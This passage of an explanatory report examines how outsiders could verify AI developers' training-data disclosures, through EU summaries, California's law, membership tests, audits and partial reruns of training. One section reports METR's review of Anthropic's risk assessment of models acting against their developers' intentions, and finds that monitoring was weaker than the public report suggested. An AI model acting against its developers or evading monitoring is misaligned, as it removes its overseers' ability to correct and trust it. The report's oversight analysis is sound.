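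Data also leave fewer traces than goods. A developer can reword, translate or delete a file after training without producing emissions that outsiders could measure. Other parties do hold some records that could be checked against a developer's report. A publisher that sells a licence keeps the contract, and a website's operator can log visits from a company's crawler, the program that collects pages. But developers also get pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that copies much of the web and gives the copies away. In that case the website's log shows only Common Crawl's visit.

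### The EU's public summaries

Since 2 August 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of the model's training content. Companies generally have until August 2027 to do the same for older models, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires companies to describe public datasets, private data, crawled pages, user data and synthetic (AI-generated) data, and to explain how they remove illegal content.

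The form asks for the top 10 per cent of the internet domains a developer crawled. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that it was unclear whether developers should rank domains separately for text, images and video, or all together. A local newspaper might be in the top tenth for text but far below it in a combined ranking by file size, because other sites' videos take up much more space. If a developer crawled a million domains, even a list that followed the form exactly would leave out 900,000 of them.

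Companies were slow to publish summaries of their training data. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz report that they searched in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded five documents from other developers on up to 242 criteria, such as whether each answer was complete and clear. Apertus, a Swiss public project, scored 93 per cent for transparency. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33 per cent, though Microsoft had not labelled the document as its EU summary. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

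In August 2026, when the Commission's power to fine companies took effect, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 training data summaries and 20 missing ones. By early December, the same Irish research group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none the researchers could find. The share of expected summaries that they found stayed at roughly two-thirds. Some of the 46 models may not need their own summary, because a single summary can cover models that are similar enough. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and one summary could cover both.

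The table shows some of the tracker's grades, which run from A+ to F. "Usefulness" measures how easily people can find, understand and act on the information.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
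| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

Only 15 of the 64 graded summaries earned a B or better for transparency, and Nvidia was the only very large company to score that high. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that most developers named Common Crawl but not which of its dated versions they had used. An outsider who knew the version could look up the pages. No developer named the specific websites it had crawled itself. Some used wording such as "may use", which left it unclear whether they had filtered out illegal content. None mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits.

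The graders had only the published documents, so a company that invented a precise list would score better than one that was honest but vague. Food labels can also be precise but wrong, even though a laboratory can test the food. US regulators tested random samples in 1994 and found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*).

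In late August, the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with copyright rules. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reports that the Commission contacted companies that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Employees may know about datasets that outsiders would not think to ask about.

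### California's law and the transparency index

California has required a "high-level summary" of training data since January 2026, covering twelve categories of information. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, describes OpenAI's version, which lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. Many large developers could truthfully publish the same list. Orr adds that even a detailed list wouldn't explain why a developer chose some data and rejected other data.

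The law gives no agency the job of enforcing it. Shen and colleagues expect the state's attorney general to enforce it through a general law against unfair competition, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A copyright holder who sued under that law would have to show a financial loss caused by the failure to disclose, not by the use of the work.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers much more than the two laws. It scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information, 20 of them about training data. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41, and training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may be due to new questions and a different set of companies, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously published.

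IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, but the AI Accountability Lab could not find an EU summary for four of IBM's models. A high score therefore doesn't show that a company has filed its EU summaries.

### Testing whether a model has seen a text

Models usually predict text they have trained on better than unfamiliar text. An outsider can give a model the first half of a passage and see whether it reproduces the rest word for word. If the developer allows it, the outsider can also measure the probability the model assigned to each word.

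Both tests can miss material that the developer used, because models don't reproduce most of what they learn from. They can also produce false alarms. Shen and colleagues cite research in which models completed passages that were not in their training data by joining fragments of similar text. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) found that tests of single texts did barely better than guessing in most settings. Some tests appeared to succeed when they compared older texts that were in the data with newer ones that were not, but they may have been detecting when the texts were written rather than whether the model had trained on them.

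Suppose a much better test recognises 60 per cent of the texts a developer used and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Authors test 1,000 books, of which the developer used 100. The test correctly flags 60 books and wrongly flags 45, so 43 per cent of the resulting accusations would be false.

The same test gives better evidence about a whole collection. If a developer never used a newspaper's archive, the test should flag about 50 of 1,000 articles. If it flags 150, the developer probably used some of the articles, about 18 per cent judging by the test's error rates. Even then, the developer might have got them from other websites that had copied them.

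An outsider also has to know which texts to test. It is therefore easier to check a declaration's correctness than its completeness.

### Court cases and audits of stored data

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over files that it would never publish. In a case that authors brought against Anthropic, a federal judge found in 2025 that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. A company's own files are much stronger evidence of its training data than guesses based on a model's answers, though downloading a book is not the same as training on it. Lawsuits are also unlikely to expose hazardous training data, such as a recipe for a nerve agent, because the person who wrote it is unlikely to sue.

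The settlement also required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. This protects the authors, but it could leave a later auditor with nothing to find.

Courts have let some copyright holders inspect stored training data. Shen and colleagues warn that inspectors who search for exact wording will miss paraphrases and translations. A search for 12 identical words in a row will also miss a copy in which someone has changed every tenth word.

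Auditors could instead read a random sample. If 1 document in 100,000 were hazardous, a collection of 10 billion would contain 100,000 hazardous documents. A sample of 100,000 documents would still have a 37 per cent chance of missing all of them. To cut that chance to 5 per cent, auditors would have to read 300,000 documents. They would also learn nothing from the sample about data that the developer kept elsewhere.

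### Repeating part of the training

An auditor who finds acceptable data in storage still needs to know that the developer trained the model on those data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to test this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They built on "proof of learning", an earlier method for showing that someone had done the work of training a model.

During training, a computer processes data in batches and adjusts the model's parameters slightly after each one. The developer saves copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, along the way. For an inspection, the developer also records the code, the order of the batches and any random numbers used. The developer then gives the inspector a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. The inspector chooses which stretches of training to repeat only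 after receiving the fingerprints. For each stretch, the inspector starts from one checkpoint, runs the declared batches and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

Suppose a developer divides its training into 1,000 segments and uses undeclared data in 10 of them. An inspector who repeats 50 segments chosen at random, using about 5 per cent of the original computation, has a 40 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. For a 97 per cent chance, the inspector would have to repeat 300.

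Choi and colleagues also tested a check that takes less computation. A model predicts a batch of data unusually well just after training on it, then partly forgets it. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the batches the developer declared for that stretch of training, the developer probably didn't train on them. In their experiments, the methods caught every attack known from research on proof of learning. But chips can give slightly different results for the same calculation, so an inspector has to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a little extra data within them.

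Two years later, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting data and code designed to fool a partial rerun as an open problem. Cryptographers are working on an alternative called a zero-knowledge proof, which could confirm that declared data produced a model without revealing the data. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated one on a model with 10 million parameters, while DeepSeek's V3 has 67,000 times as many. Proving a single training step of the smaller model took about 15 minutes.

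Even a perfect match shows only that the declared files produced the model, not where the files came from. A developer could have another model rewrite pirated books, then declare the result as synthetic data.

### Outside assessors inside AI companies

Some outsiders now see non-public material from inside AI companies. In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

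Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report. After seeing them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was about safeguards, not training data, but it is direct evidence that a published report can give a better impression than the full version, even if its main conclusion is right.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company has given six METR staff access to much of what an employee can see. Anthropic compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes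 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

A redaction could remove the kind of example that changed METR's view of the monitoring. Assessors could reduce this problem by stating whether the redacted material makes the company look better or worse. The companies also choose their assessors, as factories in Gujarat once chose their auditors. Martino Lena (2026) reports in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading developers. Either these teams or the company's chosen assessors could compare its training data summary with its stored files, if the terms of access allowed it.

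### Trade secrets and legal risk

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop California's law, arguing that it would "eviscerate" trade secret protection, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reported. Developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and a rival that learned the sources might get the benefit for much less. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI has appealed. The Knight Institute, which supports more disclosure, filed a brief in the appeal, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), arguing that the public needs to know more about AI systems.

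The ruling doesn't settle how much a company should disclose. A rival would probably learn little of value from the name of a large public website, but could learn a lot from the exact mixture of sources and how the company filtered them.

Secrecy also protects developers from lawsuits. Shen and colleagues point out that obeying California's law can expose a company to copyright and privacy claims far more expensive than the penalty for staying silent. Anthropic's settlement equals 600,000 penalties of $2,500. A developer with pirated books therefore has a strong reason to be vague, but so does one with a valuable and entirely legal collection.

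Publishing all the training data could expose people's private details or dangerous instructions. Developers could instead let people submit a document and learn whether it was in the data. Shen and colleagues found no current law that requires this. An auditor would still have to check the developers' answers against the data.

### Public summaries and confidential declarations

A future treaty could require developers or governments to send detailed, confidential declarations to a secretariat, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do for industrial plants. The table compares the errors that such declarations and public summaries could expose.

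| Error | Public summary | Confidential declaration |
|---|---|---|
| No report at all | Anyone can notice | Staff can notice |
| A website or book left out | The owner may notice if the list is detailed | Staff may miss it unless the owner complains |
| Wrong amounts | Hard to detect if the company gives only broad ranges | Staff can compare the total with training compute |
| Pirated work listed as licensed | The publisher may object if the summary names it | Staff can ask to see the contract and contact the publisher |
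| Hazardous data left out | Outsiders are unlikely to notice | An audit or partial rerun may reveal it |

Public summaries have many more potential readers than confidential declarations, including authors, journalists and former employees. Companies can overwhelm these readers by listing thousands of sources without showing which ones matter. A confidential declaration can contain much more detail, but it is useful as a check only if someone reads it. Few officials who prepare biological weapons returns regularly look at other countries' returns, and Shen and colleagues note that government agencies have few AI experts.

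Developers could combine the two by giving the full declaration only to the secretariat and publishing a short summary with a digital fingerprint of the declaration. If a lawsuit or a whistleblower later revealed that a developer had trained on a particular dataset, the secretariat could check whether the declaration had included it, and the fingerprint would show whether anyone had changed the declaration since.
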